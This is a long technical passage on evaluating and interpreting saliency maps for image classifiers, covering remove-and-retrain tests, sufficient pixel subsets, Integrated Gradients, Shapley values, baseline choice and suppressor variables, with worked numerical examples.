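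Removing features can give very different results with and without retraining, as Hooker and colleagues show in the example they use to justify retraining. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features first. Accuracy fell quickly as they removed the useless features without retraining, but when they retrained the model, it held until all 12 were gone. They conclude that the test without retraining wrongly rewards a bad ranking.

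The formula for the data suggests another interpretation, that the original model did depend on the 12 useless features. All 16 features contain a shared source of noise, and a linear model can use those 12 to subtract it from the other four. The original model's accuracy fell because it could no longer subtract the noise properly. The test without retraining therefore fairly measured what that model used, while retraining measured which features a model needs for the task.

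The same difference matters for the network that detects watermarks on cat photographs. A faithful map marks the watermark. A new network trained without the watermark can learn to recognise cats by their faces and may be just as accurate. Remove-and-retrain would then treat the watermark as unimportant and score the faithful map poorly. Hooker and colleagues note that redundant features can hide one another's importance, and they recommend removing pixels in increasing amounts to see when accuracy drops. That would show that the dataset contains redundant features, but not which of them the original network used.

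The shape of the removed area also affects the score. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), retrained accuracy did not fall for three attribution methods until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Methods with smooth maps did much better, and smoothing another method's maps improved its score.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023, revised for a workshop in 2026) examined this effect directly. Blurring a saliency map can't add information about the network, because the blur uses only the map. Yet blurring improved the remove-and-retrain score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 on ROAD, a later version of the test intended to fix some of its faults. Maps from Grad-CAM, which are already smooth, showed no clear benefit.

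A comparison of two random maps, neither based on what a network uses, suggests why. Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph. Accuracy after retraining was 71.0% when they removed scattered random pixels, but 28.2% when they removed a single random rectangle. A network can guess a missing pixel from its neighbours, but it can't do that for the middle of a large rectangle.

They also construct a case in which a map that ignores the model gets the better score. Each image has two pixels, and the label is always the value of the first. One map marks whichever pixel the model treats as important, which may be either one. A second map always marks the first pixel. Removing the first pixel always destroys all information about the label, so the second map scores higher, although it gives no information about the model.

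### Fifty pixels

Sufficiency produces the strangest maps. Carter and colleagues began with a whole CIFAR-10 image and repeatedly masked the pixel whose removal least reduced the network's confidence in its prediction, until only 5% of the pixels remained, about 51 of 1,024.

One of their networks had 95.2% accuracy on whole images and 94.8% on these fragments. With 5% of the pixels chosen at random, its accuracy was 10.1%, about what guessing would give. The three types of network they tested were on average slightly more confident about the fragments than about the whole images. Four people who tried to classify fragments of this size were right 19.2% of the time.

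A faster search gave similar results on ImageNet photographs. On average, about 9% of the image was enough for the network to be at least 90% confident. For a pizza, the sufficient pixels were mostly on the plate and the table behind it, and for a traffic light they were in the sky.

There are good reasons to take these pixels seriously as the important ones. The search leaves them exactly as they were in the photograph, and the network's output confirms that they suffice, which may suggest that the network ignores the pizza. Carter and colleagues argue that if a model relies solely on such patterns, a faithful method should display them, however nonsensical they look.

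But "the" is too strong, because a network, like Model B, may have many sufficient subsets for one image. When Carter and colleagues used their faster search on CIFAR-10, it found different subsets from the original search, many of them near the edges of the image. For one type of network, the original search favoured pixels along the bottom border only because of how it broke ties. They reply, correctly, that every subset is sufficient, but someone who sees only one could easily mistake an effect of the search method for a property of the network.

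The fragments are also extremely unusual images, and the search selects those that keep the network's confidence high. Among the enormous number of possible fragments, some may do this for reasons that have little to do with how the network classifies a whole photograph. Consistent with this, a second network of the same type classified the first network's fragments with only 25.8% accuracy.

To answer this worry, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the fragments alone. These reached about 95% accuracy on fragments of test images, so the researchers concluded that the fragments contain real statistical patterns in the dataset. But the search chose each fragment to support the original network's prediction, so the positions of the kept pixels might themselves indicate the class, and a new network could learn to use those positions. Even if the new networks didn't do this, their accuracy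 would show only that a network can use the patterns, as the 63.53% accuracy did for randomly damaged ImageNet photographs. It wouldn't show that the original network depends on them when it has the whole image.

In the pizza example, a removal test could provide part of the missing evidence. If covering the plate and table changed the prediction, the network would probably need them, though the filler itself might have caused the change. If the prediction stayed the same, the network might still use the plate as one of several clues, any of which is enough. Testing the network on photographs of other food on round plates would avoid the need for filler. If it often classified them as pizza, that would be much better evidence that it had learned to rely on the plate than the saliency map is.

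## Important as a share of the output: Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and the choice of baseline

Model B outputs "bat" because of the hitter and the glove, yet its gradient map and the map made by covering one region at a time are both blank. One response is to define a pixel's importance as its share of the difference between the output for the photograph and the output for a baseline, rather than by how the output reacts to a single change. The shares should add up to the whole difference.

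Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, motivate this with a model that has only one pixel:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$$

where $\text{ReLU}(z)$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, and after that it stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is therefore 0, and a gradient map would show the pixel as unimportant, even though nothing else could have raised the output.

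The outputs of large networks level off in the same way. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) faded a photograph in from black and found that the output for the correct class rose early and then barely changed.

### Two ways to divide the credit

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, adds up the gradients along the whole route from the baseline to the image. If $x'$ is the baseline, the score of pixel $i$ is

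$$\phi_i^{\text{IG}} = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The integral is the pixel's average gradient on a straight line from $x'$ to $x$, and the factor in front is the change in the pixel's value. In the one-pixel example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line to $x = 2$ and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is 1/2 and the pixel's value changes by 2, so the score is 1, which is the full rise in the output. On real networks, Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient calculations were usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%.

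The Shapley value is older. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a game among cooperating players. Applied to an image, it amounts to revealing the regions one at a time in a random order and recording how much the output rises when each one appears. A region's score is its average rise over all possible orders. If $v(S)$ is the output when only the regions in the set $S$ are present, and there are $n$ regions in total, then

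$$\phi_i^{\text{Sh}} = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all regions. The bracket is the rise when region $i$ joins the regions in $S$, and the fraction is the probability that exactly those regions came before it.

The pixels of a 100 by 100 image can be ordered in 10,000 factorial ways, and working through one order takes 10,000 runs of the network. People therefore sample a few orders, or score large regions instead of pixels. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is a popular family of methods for approximating Shapley values.

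### Rules for a fair division

A single experiment can check a removal score, but not a share of credit. Sundararajan and colleagues considered the available tests and concluded that none could separate a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from the effects of unnatural images. They argued instead from properties that any fair division of credit should have:

| Property | In words | In symbols |
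|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The scores add up to the difference between the two outputs. | $\sum_i \phi_i(f) = f(x) - f(x')$ |
| Sensitivity | If the image and the baseline differ only in pixel $i$, and their outputs differ, pixel $i$ gets a nonzero score. | $f(x) \ne f(x') \Rightarrow \phi_i(f) \ne 0$ |
| Dummy | A pixel that never affects the output scores zero. | $f$ does not depend on $x_i \Rightarrow \phi_i(f) = 0$ |
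| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sums of their scores. | $\phi_i(af_1 + bf_2) = a\,\phi_i(f_1) + b\,\phi_i(f_2)$ |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores. | $f_1 = f_2 \Rightarrow \phi_i(f_1) = \phi_i(f_2)$ |

Plain gradients break sensitivity, as the one-pixel example shows. Linearity is useful when several networks vote on a prediction, because the group's map is then the weighted sum of the members' maps, as *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains.

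Completeness lets us read a score as a share of the output, which we can't do with a gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that in a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given target, pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the output and all other pairs −3%. The usual pictures of saliency maps lose some of this information. Sturmfels and colleagues, for example, plotted absolute values, so scores of 3 and −2, which add up to 1, would appear as 3 and 2.

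The scores have also revealed unexpected behaviour. Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that atoms with different neighbours got identical scores in a related chemistry network, and traced this to a flaw in the network's design. In a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, they found that the name "charles" counted towards classifying a question as yes/no.

The properties narrow the choice of method but do not settle it. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) restates a theorem that any method with completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance must add up gradients along some path from the baseline to the image, or average over several such paths. Integrated Gradients is the only single-path method that also treats interchangeable pixels alike. The Shapley value, measured from a fixed baseline, also treats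 them alike, but it averages over paths that change one pixel at a time.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can divide the credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two pixel values, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an image of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first pixel, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the image. The Shapley value gives each pixel half, because the output stays at 0 until both pixels have been switched from their baseline values to their image values. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

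### Passing credit back through the layers

Two other well-known methods divide the output one layer at a time, working backwards from the prediction. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, begins with the output as the total credit. It then splits each neuron's credit $R_j$ among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what each one contributed. In its basic form,

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}}\,R_j$$

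where $x_i$ is the value of neuron $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $j$. DeepLIFT does something similar with differences. It compares each neuron's value for the image with its value for the baseline, and divides up the change. The user of basic LRP doesn't pick a baseline, but Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, point out that the method implicitly measures from zero.

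Both methods break implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues construct two small networks:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The networks subtract the 1 at different stages but give the same output for every input. For the input (3, 1), that output is 1. With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients scores the two pixels 1.5 and −0.5 in both networks. DeepLIFT, which divides changes in proportion, gives 1.5 and −0.5 for $f$ but 2 and −1 for $g$. Each pair adds up to 1, so checking completeness doesn't reveal this inconsistency. An engineer studying a network's internal workings might want the maps to differ here, but someone who wants to know which pixels the output depends on, and how they combine, would not, since the answer is the same for both networks.

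Implementation invariance applies only to the output the user chose to explain. An Integrated Gradients map of a logit can therefore change when someone adds the same function of the image to every logit.

### Half each

In the baseball photograph, let the baseline be an image with neither the hitter nor the glove, so $x' = (0,0)$ and $x = (1,1)$. On the straight line between them, both regions have the value $\alpha$. The gradient for each region is $\alpha$ in Model A, which needs both regions, and $1 - \alpha$ in Model B, which needs only one. The scores are

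$$\phi_i(f_A) = \int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \phi_i(f_B) = \int_0^1 (1-\alpha)\,d\alpha = \frac{1}{2}$$

Shapley values lead to the same result:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Rise when the first region appears | 0 | 1 |
| Rise when the second region appears | 1 | 0 |
| Average for each region | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In Model A the credit goes to whichever region is added last, and in Model B to whichever is added first. Averaging over the two orders removes this difference, so both models get the same map. The model $(h+g)/2$, in which each region adds half a point whether or not the other is present, also gets this map.

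No method of sharing credit could avoid this while keeping the same rules. The output rises by 1 in all three models and the two regions are interchangeable, so completeness and equal treatment require a score of one half for each region. The map is better than the blank one the gradient gave for Model B, because it shows that the hitter and the glove matter. But the gradient and the removal score could both show whether covering the glove would change the prediction, and this map can't. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between features or the logic of the network.

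A different baseline does separate the two models. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) works through the formula for Model A with a baseline of (1, 0), which here means a photograph with the hitter but no glove. The glove then gets all the credit. In Model B, the same baseline gives both regions zero, because the output at that baseline is already "bat". Using this baseline is equivalent to running the removal test on the glove.

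Another option is to score the pair as well as its members. The joint effect

$$f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

is 1 for Model A, −1 for Model B and 0 for the model that adds half points. Sarpong and Commey describe several methods built on this idea. The drawback is that 10,000 pixels form almost 50 million pairs, which nobody can display as a single image.

### Black pixels

Every Integrated Gradients score includes the factor $x_i - x_i'$. With a black baseline, this factor is zero for a black pixel, so the pixel scores zero however the network uses it. Sturmfels and colleagues show a photograph of a killer whale in which the black parts of the whale receive no attribution. Completeness still holds, because the scores of the remaining pixels add up to the whole difference in output.

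They compare this with a model that predicts a patient's risk from measurements including blood sugar. If the baseline and the patient's blood sugar are both zero, the measurement gets no credit for the high risk, although such a level would be fatal.

Dark pixels can get scores with a misleading sign. Suppose a network detects a lesion by its darkness, so that the output falls by 1 for each unit of brightness. The lesion has a brightness of 0.2 and healthy tissue 0.6. With a black baseline, a lesion pixel scores −1 × 0.2 = −0.2, as though it were evidence against disease. With healthy tissue as the baseline, it scores −1 × (0.2 − 0.6) = +0.4. Sundararajan and colleagues used a black baseline when they applied their method to a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina. The interiors of lesions scored negatively and the edges positively, and they concluded that the network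 focuses on the edges. That may be right, but if those lesions were darker than their surroundings, we would also expect negative interior scores from a network that detects dark spots.

A black baseline can hide an unexpected feature. Sturmfels and colleagues altered the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits so that the brightness of the top left corner indicates the digit, from black for 0 to white for 9. A network trained on these images was over 99% accurate, and removing the corner patch confirmed that it relied heavily on the corner. Maps that used the training images as baselines marked the corner. With a black baseline, the corner of every 0 would score zero because it matches the baseline.

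Other baselines have blind spots of their own:

| Baseline | Pixels that tend to score too low |
|---|---|
| Black image | Black or very dark pixels |
| Blurred copy of the image | Pixels similar to their neighbours |
| Random noise | Pixels that happen to match the noise |
| Average of the dataset's images | Pixels close to the average colour |

Sturmfels and colleagues also tried using the image furthest from the original as the baseline, which replaces each dark pixel with white and each bright pixel with black. Every pixel differs from its replacement, but the baseline still contains a lot of information about the photograph, so it represents absence poorly.

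Averaging maps from many random baselines reduces the problem with noise. Expected gradients does the same with real training images as baselines. Even then, in a linear model with weights $w_i$, averaging the scores $w_i(x_i - x_i')$ over the training images gives $w_i$ times the difference between the pixel's value and its average, so a pixel at exactly its average brightness still scores zero. Janzing and colleagues consider this reasonable, since such a pixel doesn't move the output away from its average.

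Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines by removing the highest-scoring pixels from 1,000 correctly classified photographs. Training images and uniform noise were mostly the best baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when they removed pixels by blurring them, as expected, since the map and the test then both treat a missing pixel as a blurred one. When they instead removed a box around each map's centre of mass, every baseline did about equally well, and only slightly better than a random map. They don't recommend a baseline.

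### The cat in the digit

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested how much a map can change when nothing about the classification has changed. They trained a network on MNIST with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. Then they added the same shift $m$ to every image and corrected for it in the first layer of a second network:

$$w\cdot(x + m) + (b - w\cdot m) = w\cdot x + b$$

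Here $w$ holds a neuron's weights and $b$ is the constant it adds. From this point on, the two networks perform the same calculations, so their predictions and gradients are the same.

The first shift subtracted 1 from every pixel. Gradient maps and Integrated Gradients maps with a black baseline stayed the same. Integrated Gradients maps with a baseline of all zeros changed, as did maps that multiply each gradient by the pixel's value. Next, the researchers used a checkerboard as the shift, and the checkerboard appeared in the Integrated Gradients maps for both baselines. Finally, they designed a shift from a hand-drawn cat, weak enough that the digit remained visible, and the maps showed a cat as the explanation for the digit.

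The result looks worse for Integrated Gradients than it is. After the first shift, zero stands for white instead of black, so the two maps compare the digit with different images. If the baseline shifts along with the digit, the map doesn't change, because

$$(x + m) - (x' + m) = x - x'$$

and the gradients along the route are also the same. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* includes a more general version of this among its desirable properties, under the name of affine scale invariance.

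This is still a danger in practice, because the person computing the map has to know what the input values represent. Software often rescales images before they reach the network, so a baseline of zeros may be mid-grey when the user believes it is black. Kindermans and colleagues note that a person would spot a cat in a map of a digit, but might not notice a similar distortion in a map for sound or text.

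### What an absent region looks like

The Shapley formula requires an output $v(S)$ for an image with some regions missing, so those regions must also be filled with something. One can fill them from a fixed baseline, like the one in Integrated Gradients, or fill them many times with samples from real data and average the outputs. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that this choice can determine which features get any credit, even though every version is a Shapley value and satisfies the original axioms.

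With sampling, there are two main options. If $\bar S$ is the set of missing regions, the samples can ignore the regions that are present, or they can depend on them:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

The marginal version fills in a missing glove from any photograph in the dataset, while the conditional version uses only photographs that match the regions present. If the hitter is present, the conditional version fills in the glove from photographs with hitters.

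Janzing and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that ignores one of its two features. In terms of the baseball photograph, suppose the model detects only the hitter, so $f(h,g) = h$. Half of the photographs in the dataset contain both a hitter and a glove, and the other half contain neither. For a photograph with both, the two versions give these outputs:

| Regions present | Marginal | Conditional |
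|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Hitter | 1 | 1 |
| Glove | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The marginal Shapley values are 1/2 for the hitter and 0 for the glove. The conditional values are 1/4 each, so the glove gets as much credit as the hitter even though the model ignores the glove. The dummy property holds for $v$ but fails for the model, because $v_{\text{cond}}$ depends on the dataset as well as the model.

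The effect also occurs with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten features of each patient, and seven of the ten had a weight of zero in the model. Conditional Shapley values computed from the training data gave all seven some credit, while Shapley values with a fixed baseline gave them none. The conditional scores were also fragile, because a tiny amount of random noise in the data is enough to give every patient a unique value for every feature. Knowing any single value then identifies the patient, so all ten features get exactly the same score.

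*shapr* (2025), which presents software for computing conditional Shapley values, defends them against the marginal version. It objects that the marginal version runs the model on implausible combinations of features that never occurred in training, where the output has little practical relevance, which is another form of the filler problem. Janzing and colleagues reply that hitters and gloves may go together in the world, but a program's inputs can be set separately, and the question is how they affect its output.

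For someone looking for unexpected features, Janzing and colleagues have the better argument. Suppose a network recognises cats only by a watermark, and every cat photograph in the dataset has one. Conditional Shapley values would divide the credit equally between the watermark and the cat's face, since either is enough to predict the network's output. A reader who expected the face to matter would see it highlighted and might dismiss the watermark as a minor flaw. Implausible combinations of features can also matter. The training data contains no cats without watermarks, but someone who uses the network on other photographs will give it such images.

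### Choosing the contrast

Defenders of baselines accept that the choice of baseline changes the map and see this as a strength. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that when people blame something for an outcome, they always compare the outcome, at least implicitly, with a situation in which that thing was absent. A baseline makes that comparison explicit.

Koenen and Wright give an example with numbers instead of pixels. One feature in their simulated data has an average value of 2 and adds its own value to the outcome. Its average credit is about 2 with a baseline of zero and about 0 with its own average as the baseline. Both are correct, because the first measures what the feature adds in total and the second measures what it adds beyond the usual amount. Sarpong and Commey likewise treat their two baselines for Model A as two comparisons, each with a valid answer.

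The reply works well when the user has a real contrast in mind. A radiologist might compare a patient's X-ray from today with one from last year, and the map would divide the change in predicted risk among the pixels. The reply works less well for the black image, which many people use by default, because hardly anyone wants to know why the network outputs "killer whale" for this photograph and not for a black rectangle.

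An unexpected feature makes it harder to choose a baseline, because the user can't check that the baseline lacks a feature they haven't thought of. In the watermark example, if the baseline is another cat photograph with the same watermark in the same place, the watermark's pixels match and score zero. If the baseline is a dog photograph without the watermark, those pixels can receive credit. A user who doesn't suspect the watermark might choose the dog photograph just to find out why the network output "cat" instead of "dog". But the two photographs also differ in fur, background and lighting, so the user would still have to work out which of the marked differences the network would respond to in other photographs.

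## Important as what carries information about the label: the argument from suppressors

Methods that divide up the output can give credit to a feature that has nothing to do with the true label. Hooker and colleagues' simulated data has 12 such features, which a linear model could use to subtract noise from the other four. Integrated Gradients would then give these 12 a share of the output, because the output would depend on them.

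Statisticians call a feature a suppressor if it carries no information about the label by itself but helps a model remove noise from another feature. Haufe and colleagues give a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a model can predict the disease from blood pressure more accurately if it also has the patient's age. An attribution method may then score age as important. Haufe and several co-authors have argued in a series of papers that this is a mistake, and that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label.

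### One condition on every map

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, use the data alone to define which features a map may mark. If $X_j$ is a feature and $Y$ is the true label, the permitted features are

$$\{\,j : X_j \not\perp Y\,\}$$

where $\not\perp$ means "is not statistically independent of". Haufe and colleagues state the corresponding requirement for attribution methods, the statistical association property. A method that gives feature $j$ the score $e_j$ has this property if

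$$e_j \text{ indicates importance} \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y$$

A score indicates importance if it differs from zero by more than chance would explain.

The property requires every feature that a map marks as important to carry information about the label. The map may leave out some informative features, because a model need not use all of them. A method that returned a blank map for every image would also meet this requirement, and Haufe and colleagues call the property necessary but not sufficient.

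The property doesn't exclude spurious features. The watermark on the cat photographs is associated with the label "cat", so a map may mark it. A map may also mark the hitter and the glove as long as they appear with bats more often than without them, whether the network needs both or only one.

### Subtracting the noise

The simplest case against marking suppressors is one that Haufe and colleagues call Example B:

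$$X_1 = Y - X_2$$

Here $X_2$ is a disturbance independent of $Y$, and $X_1$ is a measurement of $Y$ that the disturbance has corrupted. The best linear model gives both features a weight of 1, so its output, $X_1 + X_2$, always equals $Y$.

Suppose $Y = 3$ and $X_2 = 2$, so $X_1 = 1$. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give each feature its weight times its value, which is 1 for $X_1$ and 2 for $X_2$. $X_2$ therefore gets two thirds of the credit, even though it would not help predict $Y$ by itself.

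In Example A, the model can remove only part of the noise. The label is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and

$$X_1 = Y + H_1, \qquad X_2 = H_2$$

where $H_1$ and $H_2$ are normally distributed noise with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a correlation of $c$. The best linear classifier has the weights

$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (c s_1/s_2)^2}}$$

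The factor $\alpha$ only sets the scale. If the two noise terms are correlated, $X_2$ gets a nonzero weight, and using it improves accuracy. With $s_1 = 1$ and $c = -0.8$, a classifier using only $X_1$ is right about 84% of the time, and one using both features is right about 95% of the time. A classifier using only $X_2$ can do no better than chance.

The suppressor can even get the larger weight. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) keep these values and set $s_2^2 = 0.15$. The weight of $X_2$ is then about 0.90, more than twice that of $X_1$, so marking only the top-ranked features would still mark the suppressor.

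Haufe and colleagues suggest that lighting, weather and objects that partly hide the target could be suppressors in images. Suppose a network judges skin lesions by how dark they are, using photographs that include a white calibration card. A lesion may look dark because of its pigment or because the room was dim, and the network can use the card to correct for the room's brightness. If the lighting is unrelated to the disease, the card is a suppressor. Similarly, a network that identifies zoo animals might use the visible bars of a cage to work out which dark stripes don't belong to the animal, even if every species is equally likely to be behind bars.

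### Which methods mark suppressors

In their theoretical paper, Wilming and colleagues worked out what several methods do with Example A:

| Method | Score of the suppressor $X_2$ |
|---|---|
| Gradient | $w_2$ |
| LIME | Roughly proportional to $w_2$ |
| Shapley values, marginal version | $w_2x_2$ |
| Shapley values, conditional version | Generally nonzero, and depends on $x_1$ as well as $x_2$ |
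| Permutation importance (rise in error after shuffling the feature's values) | $2w_2^2s_2^2$ |
| Pattern (covariance between the feature and the model's output) | 0 |

Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation are also on Haufe and colleagues' list of methods that credit suppressors.

Pattern measures how the output varies with each feature in the data. It gives $X_2$ a score of zero because the weight on $X_2$ cancels the noise that $X_2$ shares with $X_1$, leaving an output uncorrelated with $X_2$. Conditional Shapley values also use the data, but they can give $X_2$ a nonzero score. Another version of Shapley values divides up a model's overall fit to the data, and its score for the suppressor depends on how it handles missing features. The score is zero if it uses the same trained model for every subset of features, and negative if it trains a separate model for each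 subset.

Wilming and colleagues had earlier tested methods for scoring pixel importance on 8-by-8-pixel images. The label affected patches in the upper left and lower left corners. A disturbance unrelated to the label affected the upper left and upper right corners, so a classifier could use the upper right to remove the disturbance from the upper left. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images each and trained linear classifiers on them. Even when the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, gradients, LIME, SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation all gave substantial scores to the upper right corner. Relevance propagation and two permutation methods scored the upper right much higher than the lower left, which contained the label's signal without the disturbance.

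Pattern and its extension to neural networks, PatternNet, came closest to marking only the pixels associated with the label. But PatternNet's maps for single images looked much like its average map and barely resembled the images. The researchers suspect that the statistics of the whole dataset dominate these maps, which would make them a poor guide to why a network classified a particular image as it did.

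More recent work moves beyond linear classifiers. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) tests methods on images with built-in suppressors, including brain scans with artificial lesions. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) compared 16 attribution methods on a benchmark from *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023). The methods located the informative shapes less precisely when neighbouring background pixels were correlated, as one would expect if the networks used the background to remove noise. Three of the five techniques for removing these correlations restored most of the lost precision. But each technique required training a new network on the processed images, so none gives a better map of the original network.

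All of these researchers added the suppressors deliberately. Wilming and colleagues say that the effect of suppressors on maps in practice is hard to estimate and may differ a lot between applications. A map may also mark an uninformative feature because it is conspicuous. Haufe and colleagues cite a controlled study in which methods favoured conspicuous features whether or not they were informative.

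### What a reader might wrongly conclude

Haufe and colleagues argue that suppressors undermine the main uses of saliency maps, one of which is diagnosing faults in a model. A dermatologist who sees the calibration card highlighted may reject an accurate network, because the map looks just like one from a second network that has learned to exploit a hospital tag. Removing the tag from the training images would force the second network to learn something better, but removing the card would only make the first network less accurate.

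A hiring model that gives weight to a protected attribute, such as sex, poses the same problem. The model may be favouring one sex, or it may be subtracting the effect of sex from another feature. In Example B the output always equals $Y$, so it is independent of $X_2$ even though the model uses $X_2$. If an engineer deleted $X_2$, the model would have only $X_1$, which varies with $X_2$. She could therefore introduce the dependence she was trying to prevent.

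Suppressors can mislead scientists too. In an example from Wilming and colleagues, a disease is equally common in both sexes, but the normal level of a marker for the disease differs by sex. A model therefore corrects the marker for sex. A clinician who sees that sex influences the prediction wrongly concludes that sex is a risk factor.

Someone might also use a map to decide what to change. Changing a suppressor may change the prediction but can't change the disease. As Haufe and colleagues acknowledge, the same is true of many informative features, because treating a symptom need not affect the condition that causes it. The statistical association property would rule out the suppressor as a treatment target but not the symptom.

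### True to the model or true to the data

The opposing view is that $X_2$ is important because the model computes with it. In Example B, changing the second input from 2 to 5 while the first stays at 1 doubles the output from 3 to 6, and a faithful map should mark an input that can do this. Any association between $X_2$ and the label is a property of the data, so a map that omits $X_2$ because it lacks this association misrepresents the model.

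Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the right choice between marginal Shapley values and conditional ones, which take correlations between features into account, depends on the application. In one example, they took a model that predicts loan defaults and set each applicant's features to the average one at a time, in the order given by each type of Shapley value. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal order. An applicant who wants to change the model's prediction needs to know which inputs the model uses.

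Their other example is a search for genes that affect how leukaemia responds to a drug. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. Conditional Shapley values found more of the 40. The model tended to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest, and the conditional values spread the credit across the group. A biologist choosing genes for further tests would rather have the whole group than the one gene this model happened to use.

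Chen and colleagues nevertheless think being true to the model is best for most uses of explanations, where the goal is to explain the model itself. Sarpong and Commey likewise call marginal values the natural choice for debugging.

Conditional values aren't what Haufe and colleagues are asking for, however. In Example B, let $Y$ and $X_2$ be normally distributed with averages of 0 and equal variances. Knowing that $X_1 = 1$ raises the expected output from 0 to 0.5, and adding $X_2 = 2$ raises it to 3. Knowing only $X_2$ leaves it at 0. The conditional Shapley values are therefore

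$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(0.5 + 3) = 1.75, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0 + 2.5) = 1.25$$

The suppressor still gets more than 40% of the credit, because it becomes informative once $X_1$ is known.

### Dimming the room or editing the photograph

Haufe and colleagues claim that intervening on $X_2$ in Example B would not affect the model's output. By this they mean changing the disturbance in the world, so their claim is consistent with the calculation in which the output went from 3 to 6. That calculation changed only a number fed into the algorithm, as Janzing and colleagues do.

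| | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | Output | True $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| $X_2$ changes to 5 in the world | −2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Only the second input changes to 5 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 3 |

In the world, the disturbance also affects $X_1$, and the two changes cancel out. Dimming the room darkens both the lesion and the card, so the network's diagnosis stays the same. Editing the photograph to darken only the card would make the network overestimate the darkness of the room, and it could misjudge the lesion. (In Example A, changing the noise in the world can still affect the output, because the model cancels only part of it.)

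Wilming and colleagues object to changing one input at a time because correlated features don't vary independently, which is much the same objection that *shapr* raises to marginal Shapley values. But the correlations may not always hold when people use the model. A reflection could fall on the card but not on the lesion, or another clinic might use a grey card. The network would then make mistakes that people could not have anticipated from a map with the statistical association property.

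That makes such a map a poor choice for finding unexpected features. Wilming and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by marking only features that both influence the model and are associated with the label. Such a map would include the watermark but leave out the calibration card. It seems better to mark everything the model uses and then check the association separately. If a small classifier trained on pictures of the card alone does no better than chance, the card probably isn't a shortcut like the watermark, and the developer can investigate what else the network uses it for.

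### When neither feature is informative alone

Checking features one at a time can go wrong, because some features carry information only in combination. The standard example is exclusive or, known as XOR, in which the label is 1 if exactly one of two features is 1:

| $X_1$ | $X_2$ | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If all four rows are equally common, the label is 1 half the time whatever the value of $X_1$, and the same holds for $X_2$. Neither feature on its own is associated with the label, so a map that satisfies the statistical association property cannot mark either as important. But together they determine the label, and a model that always gets it right must use both.

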